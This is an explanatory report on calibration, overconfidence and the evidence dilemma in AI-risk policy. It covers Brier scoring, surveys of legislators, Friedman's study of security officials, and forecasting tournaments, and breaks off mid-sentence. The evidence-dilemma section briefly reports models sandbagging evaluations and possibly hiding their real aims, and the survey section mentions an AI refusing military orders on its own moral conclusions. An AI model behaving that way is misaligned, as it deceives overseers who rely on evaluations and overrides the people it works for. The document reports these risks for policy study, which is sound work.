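# How governments and AI developers decide when their beliefs about AI risk are uncertain and poorly calibrated

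## Calibration, overconfidence and the evidence dilemma

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising research, holding a conversation and operating a computer for their user. ChatGPT is the best known. The harms that worry governments range from fraud and cyberattacks, which already happen, to help with building biological weapons and what researchers call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Nobody knows how likely the worst of these harms are. Officials and companies have to decide what to do anyway, and every choice, including doing nothing yet, depends on some belief about how big the danger is. The tools for judging such beliefs are older than the AI debate and come mostly from weather forecasting, decision theory and the study of intelligence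 agencies.

Different decision-makers face different choices. A legislator votes on whether developers must test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. A regulator applying such a law has to set a threshold for when those duties begin, such as an amount of training computation. A head of government chooses whether to hold domestic companies to rules that rival countries may not adopt. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, decide whether to release a model when test results are ambiguous. In 2025 several of them released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This review of the evidence had over 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel from more than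 30 countries and international bodies.

Each of these people has an adviser, who makes a seemingly smaller decision about which number or word to give them. A single percentage leaves out a lot about the belief behind it, and the adviser's choice can still go badly. In spring 2011, US analysts and officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*.

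### High, confident, well-informed, calibrated

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. It is more confident the further it lies from 50 percent in either direction. Suppose one senator thinks there is a 95 percent chance that by 2030 somebody will use an AI model in an attack that kills a thousand people, and another puts the chance at 1 percent. The second senator has the lower credence but is more confident. A 1 percent credence means being 99 percent sure that no such attack will happen, though it can sound like modest scepticism.

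A listener can't learn from either number how much the senator knows. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish a probability from the soundness of its basis. An election analyst who gives a candidate a 50 percent chance may have finished a rigorous study showing an even race, or may not have looked at the race at all. A confident estimate can also rest on little knowledge of the case. A doctor who has run no tests can tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a particular disease, because the disease is rare. Over many patients, the doctor will be right about as often as the estimate implies, but the doctor knows almost nothing about this patient.

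Confusingly, intelligence agencies use "confidence" to mean how sound the basis for a judgement is, not how probable the judgement is. In 2007 the CIA director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush on al-Kibar, a site in Syria that looked like a nuclear reactor. Hayden was practically sure that it belonged to a weapons programme, but said he had only low confidence in that judgement because his analysts could find no reprocessing facility and no weaponisation effort. Bush decided not to strike. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts had failed to distinguish probability from confidence, and the published reports did not make clear how far the conclusion about weapons rested on prior beliefs about Saddam Hussein. It is safer to use "confident" to describe the probability and "well-informed" to describe the basis for it.

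Friedman and Zeckhauser assess how well-informed a judgement is by asking how far it rests on evidence about the case at hand, how wide a range of estimates a reasonable person could hold, and how much new information would be likely to shift the estimate. Climate scientists do well on the first count and less well on the second, because their simulations are detailed but different models and data sets give substantially different answers. Under standard expected-utility theory, a 50 percent estimate counts the same in a single bet whether the evidence behind it is weak or strong. The difference matters a good deal to a legislator who can postpone the vote, because six months of testing might move a weakly supported 50 percent to 10 or 90, which is a reason to test first (economists speak of the value of information). It also matters politically, since many people think it wrong for a government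 to impose burdens on anyone without concrete evidence.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. Of all the things a calibrated senator calls 90 percent likely, about 90 percent happen. Calibration therefore describes a set of judgements rather than a single one. It also requires little knowledge. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose a dry day.

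### Scoring a record

Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than the record warrants. To measure it, along with everything else that makes a forecaster good or bad, researchers mostly use a formula from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring system that a forecaster could not play by announcing something other than what he believed. The usual modern version takes the stated probability *p* of each claim, subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false), squares the gap, and averages over all *N* claims:

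Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scale runs to 2.)

Suppose an official makes 100 claims about AI, gives each a 90 percent chance of being true, and 60 turn out to be true. The gap between the stated probability and the outcome is 0.1 for each true claim and 0.9 for each false one, so the squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.81. The table compares this answer with two more cautious ones for the same 100 claims.

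| Answer to all 100 claims | Squared gap on each of 60 true claims | Squared gap on each of 40 false claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confident official scores worse than a colleague who gives every claim a 50% chance, even though the official was right more often than not. Squaring the errors makes the penalty for the 40 misses so large that it outweighs the benefit of usually being right.

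If a fraction *f* of the claims is true and the official gives the same answer *p* to all of them, the score equals *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². The first term is the penalty for not being able to tell the true claims from the false ones, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second is the penalty for bad calibration, here 0.3² = 0.09. By the same formula, saying "90 percent" scores better than saying "50 percent" only if more than 70 of the 100 claims are true.

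Friedman (2025) calculates in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that someone who picks probabilities at random gets an average score of 0.335, about as bad as this official's. The example is realistic, since the national security officials he surveyed were right 57 percent of the time when they gave a probability of 90 percent. Brier warned early on that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to win by forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

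Directional error differs from overconfidence. It means missing consistently to one side, for example by expecting too little progress in AI. Suppose a panel gives 50 percent to each of 100 technical milestones, and 80 of them arrive on time. The panel has badly underestimated progress, but it was underconfident if anything, so telling its members to be humbler would not help. The two faults can also occur together, as when someone gives 5 percent to milestones that arrive half the time. Those forecasts are both too extreme and too low, and working out how much of each fault is present requires checking the forecaster's whole record, including high forecasts as well as low ones.

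### What nobody can score

Measuring calibration requires many judgements with known outcomes. If a general gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or he may have been unlucky, and one battle isn't enough to tell which. Friedman uses this example to explain why researchers pool judgements. They can then check whether generals won about 70 percent of all the battles they rated at 70 percent.

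There is no such pool for AI catastrophes. If none happens in 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance will score better than one who gave it 30 percent, but both considered that outcome more likely than not, so it is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Rarity would make forecasts hard to tell apart even if history could be repeated many times. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1 percent a year. Over a very long run, a forecaster who always says 1 percent gets an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says 5 percent gets 0.0115. The scores are very close, yet a fivefold difference in the estimate could easily change how much a government should spend.

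The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI would be a one-time event that has not happened yet, so nobody has a track record in predicting it. Forecasters can be scored on nearer questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test by a given date, but nobody knows whether skill at those carries over to the large and vague questions. The relevant expertise is also split between AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), who know forecasting, and there is no data on whom to trust more.

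Deep uncertainty differs from measurable risk in that there is no record to check estimates against. An actuary cannot say which drivers will crash this year but can say roughly how many, and anyone who doubts the figure can check it against last year's claims. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Forecasts of AGI fit that description fairly well. Some of the influential models depend on an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and such estimates span orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timing and danger. Each of them can still state a probability, but they have no agreed way to find out who is wrong.

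The evidence is stronger for some AI risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities to be robust, while researchers studying risks from future capabilities have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. A politician who says that "the science on AI risk is uncertain" therefore fails to distinguish the questions on which researchers could collect statistics this year from the rest.

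### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that fail or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The term was already in the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised a state government, and Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), soon adopted it.

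Overconfidence is harmful here because it makes a hard choice look easy. Someone who is certain that the danger is imaginary will wait, and someone who is certain that it is imminent will act, without either of them seeing a dilemma.

Evidence about AI risk arrives slowly, partly because the science is immature. Developers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and their pre-release tests poorly predict what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a regulator who saw only those scores would have missed the change. Some models have also performed worse in evaluations than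 in other settings, which is known as sandbagging, so a reassuring result can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Developers hold much of the existing evidence. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep a lot of this to themselves, sometimes for decent reasons such as security or trade secrets. They also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The evidence companies release also needs some caution, since the 2025 edition warned that economic incentives may bias what they collect about their own products.

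Slow institutions make the evidence dilemma worse. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, whereas a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force. For example, the regulator's threshold counts only training computation, but developers have since learned to get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Bengio and colleagues also point to market failures, since much of the harm from AI falls on third parties and a company that pauses for more tests can lose customers to one that does not. In their account, the dilemma arises from gaps in the science and from information that developers hold, and markets and institutions compound it.

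The dilemma is sharper when the harm may arrive before the evidence. Google DeepMind's researchers think the evidence will often come first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that AI progress does not usually come in large sudden jumps if the inputs grow steadily, so a developer can put off addressing some risks until the relevant capability is closer and the remedy is easier to design. The paper concedes that precautions taken on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but it still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harms are severe. The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives a reason in its discussion of loss of control. If progress were extremely rapid and models commonly hid their real aims behind good behaviour, waiting until the danger became clear might not leave enough time for the technical work needed to address it. Two officials who give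 the same probability of disaster may therefore disagree about how soon to act because they disagree about whether the evidence will arrive in time.

Who asks for more evidence, and why, also matters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. A standard of proof that sounds neutral can lead governments to neglect the risks that nobody has yet had the means to study. The paper proposes "evidence-seeking policy", in which the first aim of regulation is to learn more about the risks. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because testing and reporting requirements also cost money and can target the wrong thing, though a misguided reporting rule is probably easier to repeal than a misguided ban.

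## How well officials know AI risk and judge uncertainty

A legislature has to pass any law that makes AI developers test and report, and many legislators admit that they know little about AI. In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, YouGov polled a representative sample of more than 100 British MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Only 23 percent felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44 percent felt optimistic about it, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). So at least 21 percent were optimistic about AI without feeling that they understood its implications. The government was leaving AI to existing regulators, but only 6 percent of MPs believed that those regulators had the necessary skills, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

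In 2022 and 2023, researchers asked elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships what they expected from AI up to 2050. Most foresaw more surveillance (83 percent) and more misinformation (69 percent), though 62 percent thought AI would be good for innovation. Support for regulation rose between the two surveys. But 52 percent felt inadequately informed, and 57 percent did not expect to make any decisions about AI soon.

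That second expectation is out of date, at least above the local level. By June 2026, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank economist, told the magazine that congressional staff come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Companies fill this knowledge gap with briefings that suit their own interests. Hammond's organisation trains congressional staff in AI policy, so he has some stake in the gap being large, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, described much the same problem.

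There is less evidence from other parts of the world. According to the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff before designing a training programme, and found uneven knowledge and significant gaps in their awareness of how to govern AI.

Most of this evidence is self-assessment or the impressions of people who work with politicians. An MP who has read enough to see how much is unsettled may well report less understanding than a colleague who has read very little. The polls therefore show that many officials doubt their own understanding, but not how much they know.

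### What officials say about the risks

State legislators were already worried about AI before ChatGPT was released. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of legislators conducted between late 2021 and early 2022. In it, 73 percent chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were "a major concern" over one that expected the risks to be fairly easy to address, and 65 percent said it was better to start regulating right away than to wait. The two parties hardly differed on either question.

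The sample is a weakness. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices answered, about 2 percent. Those 129 resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, length of service and chamber, though Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. But the people who answered a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. Some of the questions were also too easy to agree with, such as one about the "careful management" of AI, which 96 percent supported.

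The 2026 polls reach more senior people. Between February and April, the consultancy Penta polled 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and what it calls key opinion formers. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that 51 percent put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, followed by cryptocurrencies at 34 percent and healthcare costs at 27 percent. Democrats, who were more in favor of regulation, were less likely than Republicans to use AI daily and more than twice as likely to avoid it entirely. Many of them are therefore judging the technology with little experience of using it, though that doesn't make them wrong about the risks.

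Officials can also want a law without expecting it to pass. In a poll of Capitol Hill staff that Punchbowl News published by May 2024, 63 percent said the member they worked for considered it important to pass legislation on AI risks in that Congress, but only 13 percent thought Congress was likely to regulate AI that year.

Officials who want AI rules disagree about who should make them. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57 percent of congressional aides favour a combination of federal and state rules. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll of 40 Ohio state legislators in March 2026. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted federal regulation and 7 percent state regulation. Among Republicans, 40 percent wanted state regulation and 28 percent federal,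 while roughly a quarter were undecided. The percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would make the 7 percent one person. Most of the Ohio respondents used AI in their legislative work, and only 3 percent thought people should avoid it.

Lawmakers who say AI is risky may have very different risks in mind. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 at which one member worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness, and a third feared that an AI system might refuse to let US forces use lethal force because of its own moral conclusions. All three could truthfully tell a pollster that they were concerned about AI risk and still disagree completely about what a law should do. More than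 125 British lawmakers have been much more specific, backing a campaign to have "superintelligence" recognised as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). But they are volunteers from two houses with well over a thousand members between them, so their number is weak evidence of what the typical lawmaker believes.

Officials can also sound different in joint reports than in polls. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the risks in reports by US state AI committees with a catalogue of risks from the research literature. The committees acknowledged benefits and risks but consistently gave the benefits more emphasis. These reports are negotiated public documents, so committee members may privately be more worried than the reports suggest.

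These figures count how many officials are concerned or want regulation, not how likely they think a disaster is. One official might want regulation because of a 2 percent chance of disaster, while another opposes it despite a 20 percent chance. Researchers also can't tell from them whether officials are overconfident, because an opinion such as "the risks are a major concern" can't be checked against an outcome. To measure overconfidence, they need officials to state probabilities for claims that can be checked.

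### Sixty thousand judgements by security officials

The largest public collection of such judgements comes from national security. Between 2015 and 2023, Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and one school each in Canada and Norway. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to study at such colleges. The participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were active-duty military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and elsewhere. The colleges ran the survey as part of their courses in return for individual feedback. In most cohorts over 90 percent of students took part, so there was little self-selection, unlike in the surveys of legislators.

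Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about the present, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were not supposed to look anything up.

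*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* plots the results as a calibration curve, which shows how often statements proved true at each stated probability. A perfectly calibrated group would produce a straight diagonal line. The officials' curve was much flatter. Statements they called 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time, and statements they called 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time (58 in the article's introduction). When officials claimed complete certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

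Friedman compares them with two groups of outsiders. One group took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that recruited more than 2,000 members of the public. The other was 775 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took the same survey as one of the War College cohorts.

| Stated probability | True: security officials | True: Good Judgment Project | True: Mechanical Turk |
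|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 percent | 75 percent | 55 percent |
| 95 percent | 62 percent | 85 percent | 55 percent |

The comparison with the Good Judgment forecasters is rough because they answered different questions. It is more damaging that the officials did only about as well as the paid online workers, because one might expect a career in security to teach people when to doubt themselves. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that Friedman has found similar overconfidence among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

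The average official's Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of officials scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent every time. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. If they had kept their ranking of the statements and moved every answer closer to 50 percent, 96 percent of them would have scored better.

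Friedman advises treating a likely outcome as closer to 60 percent than 90, and an unlikely one as closer to 40 than 10. Applying this mechanically to AI catastrophes would be a mistake. If a senator puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack with AI at 1 percent, it would be unreasonable to raise that to 40 percent because colonels are overconfident. About a third of the survey statements that officials rated at 10 percent turned out to be true, but far fewer than a third of all imaginable disasters happen. The survey still suggests that the senator's feeling of near-certainty is weak evidence by itself.

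The officials also found it easier to believe claims than to disbelieve them. Their 90 percent answers were 33 points too high, while their equally confident 10 percent answers were 22 points too low. The survey's choice of statements could have caused this difference, so Friedman ran an experiment. He asked a random half of the participants for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent in 244 of them.

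Friedman suggests that people can more easily imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false, or that they tend to agree with any claim put to them. He connects this with US analysts' conclusion that the aluminium tubes Iraq was importing in 2002 were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes were actually for conventional rockets. If the analysts had given equal attention to each possible use, they might have been less sure that the tubes were for centrifuges.

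For AI, the same bias could lead an official to overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on the question. If an adviser asks how likely it is that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, the official's estimate will probably be somewhat too high. The estimate will probably also be too high if the adviser asks how likely the model's safeguards are to hold, but this time the error will reassure the official. Asking both questions in a briefing would at least expose the contradiction.

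Friedman's participants were overconfident even when they didn't have to use percentages, which officials rarely think in. Some answered in the standard phrases of US intelligence reports instead, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time. Participants were even more overconfident in the 2,546 answers that required predicting the future rather than judging present facts, though those questions may have been harder.

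The most encouraging result is that brief training improved officials' scores. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short explanation of how earlier cohorts had done, which took them two minutes on average. It included a calibration curve and the fact that almost everyone would have scored better with more cautious answers. These officials then got a better average Brier score (0.274) than the 643 who had not read it (0.291).

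That difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with how much officials vary. The training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained score and the 0.25 benchmark, so trained officials still did worse than the benchmark. They were also no better at telling true statements from false ones. Their average answer was 23 points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 for untrained officials, and this extra caution accounts for 91 percent of the improvement. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a day. The improvement is still large for two minutes of reading, and the colleges have since built the training into their core courses.

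### Analysts at work

Telling people to be less sure helps only if they are overconfident, and professional forecasters sometimes aren't. Friedman summarises three studies of real intelligence assessments. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat and found the analysts systematically underconfident. When analysts like these call something 75 percent likely, it happens more often than that. Nicholas Miller (2022) studied 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) scored 99 forecasts by US analysts on a range of subjects and found them overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall.

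Chance can strongly affect the results of the smaller studies. If a perfectly calibrated analyst gives 20 forecasts a probability of 80 percent, the share that comes true will often be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent. A set of 99 forecasts spread over several levels of probability can reveal serious miscalibration but can't measure it precisely. The Canadian set is large enough to take seriously, although it comes from a single office.

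Effort partly explains why colonels filling in a survey were so overconfident while Canadian analysts were too cautious. Friedman concedes that officials put less work into a survey than into a real decision, and he presents his results as a measure of intuition. The analysts were also writing about a region they studied full-time, whereas a survey can jump from oil exports to refugees to troop numbers. Some scholars also argue that intelligence agencies discourage their staff from taking risks in their analysis. An analyst may have to explain a failed bold forecast to a superior, but saying "likely" when the right answer was "almost certain" causes no embarrassment. A survey with private feedback carries no such penalty. These explanations all seem plausible, but no study has given the same questions to the same people under both conditions, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes.

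Overly cautious estimates can also delay decisions. If analysts tell a minister that something is 60 percent likely when they could have said 90 percent, the minister may wait for evidence that isn't needed.

Friedman argues that intuitions matter even where careful analysis is available, because first impressions tend to anchor later thinking and leaders often skip the analysis. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and relied on the assumption that US forces could easily stabilise the country. Group discussion can correct errors when members hold different views, but when they already agree, it tends to make their positions more extreme.

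Most legislators who form a view of AI risk are probably closer to the colonels than to the Canadian analysts, because they have many other subjects to deal with, decide quickly, and never see their judgements scored. A government institute that spends months assessing one model is in a better position. Even so, the Canadian result may overstate how well such an institute judges AI risk, because events in the Middle East regularly let analysts test their judgement, and AI catastrophes are not frequent enough for that.

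Even intelligence analysts, who most need scores for the accuracy of their judgments, rarely get them. The US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their own accuracy, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. In every cohort Friedman surveyed, participants told him they had never encountered such feedback, or even the idea that it was possible.

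### How officials respond to evidence

Friedman's training experiment shows that officials will adjust how sure they are when they see data about people like themselves, but it doesn't show whether they would change their minds about AI. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment that is the closest thing to a test of this. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, sending each one of six emails at random.

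Some of the emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him, or the growing competition between the US and China. Others offered expert information and fact sheets. A control group got only background about the think tank. All the emails invited the legislators to a webinar on AI, and the researchers recorded who clicked on the material, who registered and who attended. The stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control email. Expert information raised it by about as much, which surprised the researchers, given how much money governments put into technical expertise. Emails about ethics and emails about economic competition did equally well with legislators in both parties.

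Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories are as persuasive as expert information and help legislators get up to speed. The first claim goes beyond the data, because a click shows that a subject line worked, not that anyone believed anything new. The second claim is doubtful too. Robert Williams's arrest shows that facial recognition can lead police to arrest an innocent person, but a legislator who reads about it doesn't learn how often such errors occur, which they would need to know to decide on regulation.

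Legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI were significantly more likely to engage, which suggests that people seek knowledge when they lack it. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than those that meet for a month a year, so the places with the least expertise of their own were the hardest to reach.

The source of information about AI also matters to legislators. Jacobson and colleagues asked their 129 respondents to rank seven kinds of source by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academics highly, placing them second on average for ethical and social questions and third for security and economic ones. The two parties may therefore give different weight to a developer's test result, even if nobody disputes the numbers, but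 would treat the same result from a university more similarly.

Two Colorado bills fit this pattern. In 2021 the state legislature debated a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, insurers and business groups testified against it or asked for radical changes, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics gave evidence for a bill to restrict facial recognition, and some of the politicians who had vocally opposed the insurance bill supported this one. The academics may have persuaded them. But the second bill also dealt with a different subject and faced opposition from different companies, and two bills are too few to separate these explanations.

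Idaho legislators who disagreed about whether a risk existed still agreed on a way to find out more, which is the hope behind evidence-seeking policy. In 2019 a bill there would have required proof that the software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers dismissed that bias as "a theoretical potential problem", less pressing than the known unfairness of the existing bail system. The sponsor then replaced the requirement with one that let the public inspect the software's data and documents, and the legislature passed that version unanimously.

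None of this research measured what officials believed about AI risk before and after they saw evidence. Friedman scored beliefs about armies and oil exports. Schiff and Schiff studied AI, but they measured clicks rather than beliefs. It is therefore unclear how much a worrying test result would change the typical legislator's beliefs, or whether a reassuring one would change anyone's.

Testing only helps a decision if the person deciding responds enough to the result. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous and would restrict it only above 70 percent. A good test might justify moving to 90 percent or to 10, depending on the result. If the official moves only a quarter of that distance, to 60 or 40 percent, the model will go unrestricted either way. Researchers could easily study how officials actually respond by showing a random group of legislators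 a real safety evaluation and asking them for the probability that the model is dangerous before and after they read it.

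## How accurate expert forecasts of AI progress have been

Officials who doubt their own judgement about AI can ask experts, but this helps only if the experts are more accurate. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed on questions as basic as how the Cold War was going, and he wondered what the word "expert" meant, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock then spent two decades collecting and scoring political experts' predictions. On average, the experts did no better than crude rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has gathered much of the evidence on whether people do any better at forecasting AI.

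### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in one of those subjects. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

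The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Three asked how well language models would do on standard tests, or benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

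| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The Olympiad forecast can be scored as a yes-or-no claim. The superforecasters gave the outcome a 2.3 percent chance, for a Brier score of about 0.95, and the domain experts gave it 8.6 percent, for a score of about 0.84. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50 percent. Even so, about one in forty events that well-calibrated forecasters call 2.3 percent likely will happen.

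The benchmark figures need a different reading because participants were predicting a score. If the percentages are the chance they gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50 percent, because the actual score would sometimes fall in the upper part of the forecaster's range and sometimes in the lower part. Both groups averaged well below 50 percent, the superforecasters further below, so both expected too little progress.

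It is harder to say how surprising this should be, because the four questions weren't independent. Similar language models took all of these tests, so anyone who misjudged how fast such models would improve after 2022 was bound to miss several at once. All four results landed in the top fifth of the superforecasters' range. For a calibrated group, the chance of that would be about one in 600 if the questions were independent, and closer to one in five if the four results always rose and fell together.

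Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before the tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasts from 2021 that badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. It also describes a follow-up contest for 2023, organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters again expected too little progress. Experts also thought AI would take years to reach milestones such as writing a high-school history essay. In the earlier contests, experts underestimated progress more than the other forecasters did, whereas in the tournament the superforecasters were further off. Officials therefore have no consistent reason, based on this record, to prefer one group over the other.

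### Specialists, superforecasters and straight lines

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at the level of the bottom 3 percent of participants.

The domain experts' better results on AI may not come from knowing more about AI. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology, where both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year,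 while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Two fields are too few to show that specialists are generally optimistic about their own technology, but the pattern makes the AI results weaker evidence that the experts understood AI better.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This makes the failure weaker evidence of poor forecasting, because an algorithm that always predicts no nuclear attack will be right every year until one happens. The comparison also combines questions on all subjects, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

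Combining forecasts helped a lot. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. To see why, suppose two advisers give probabilities of 30 and 70 percent to something that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29. An official who takes the midpoint, 50 percent, scores 0.25. For any number of forecasters and any outcome:

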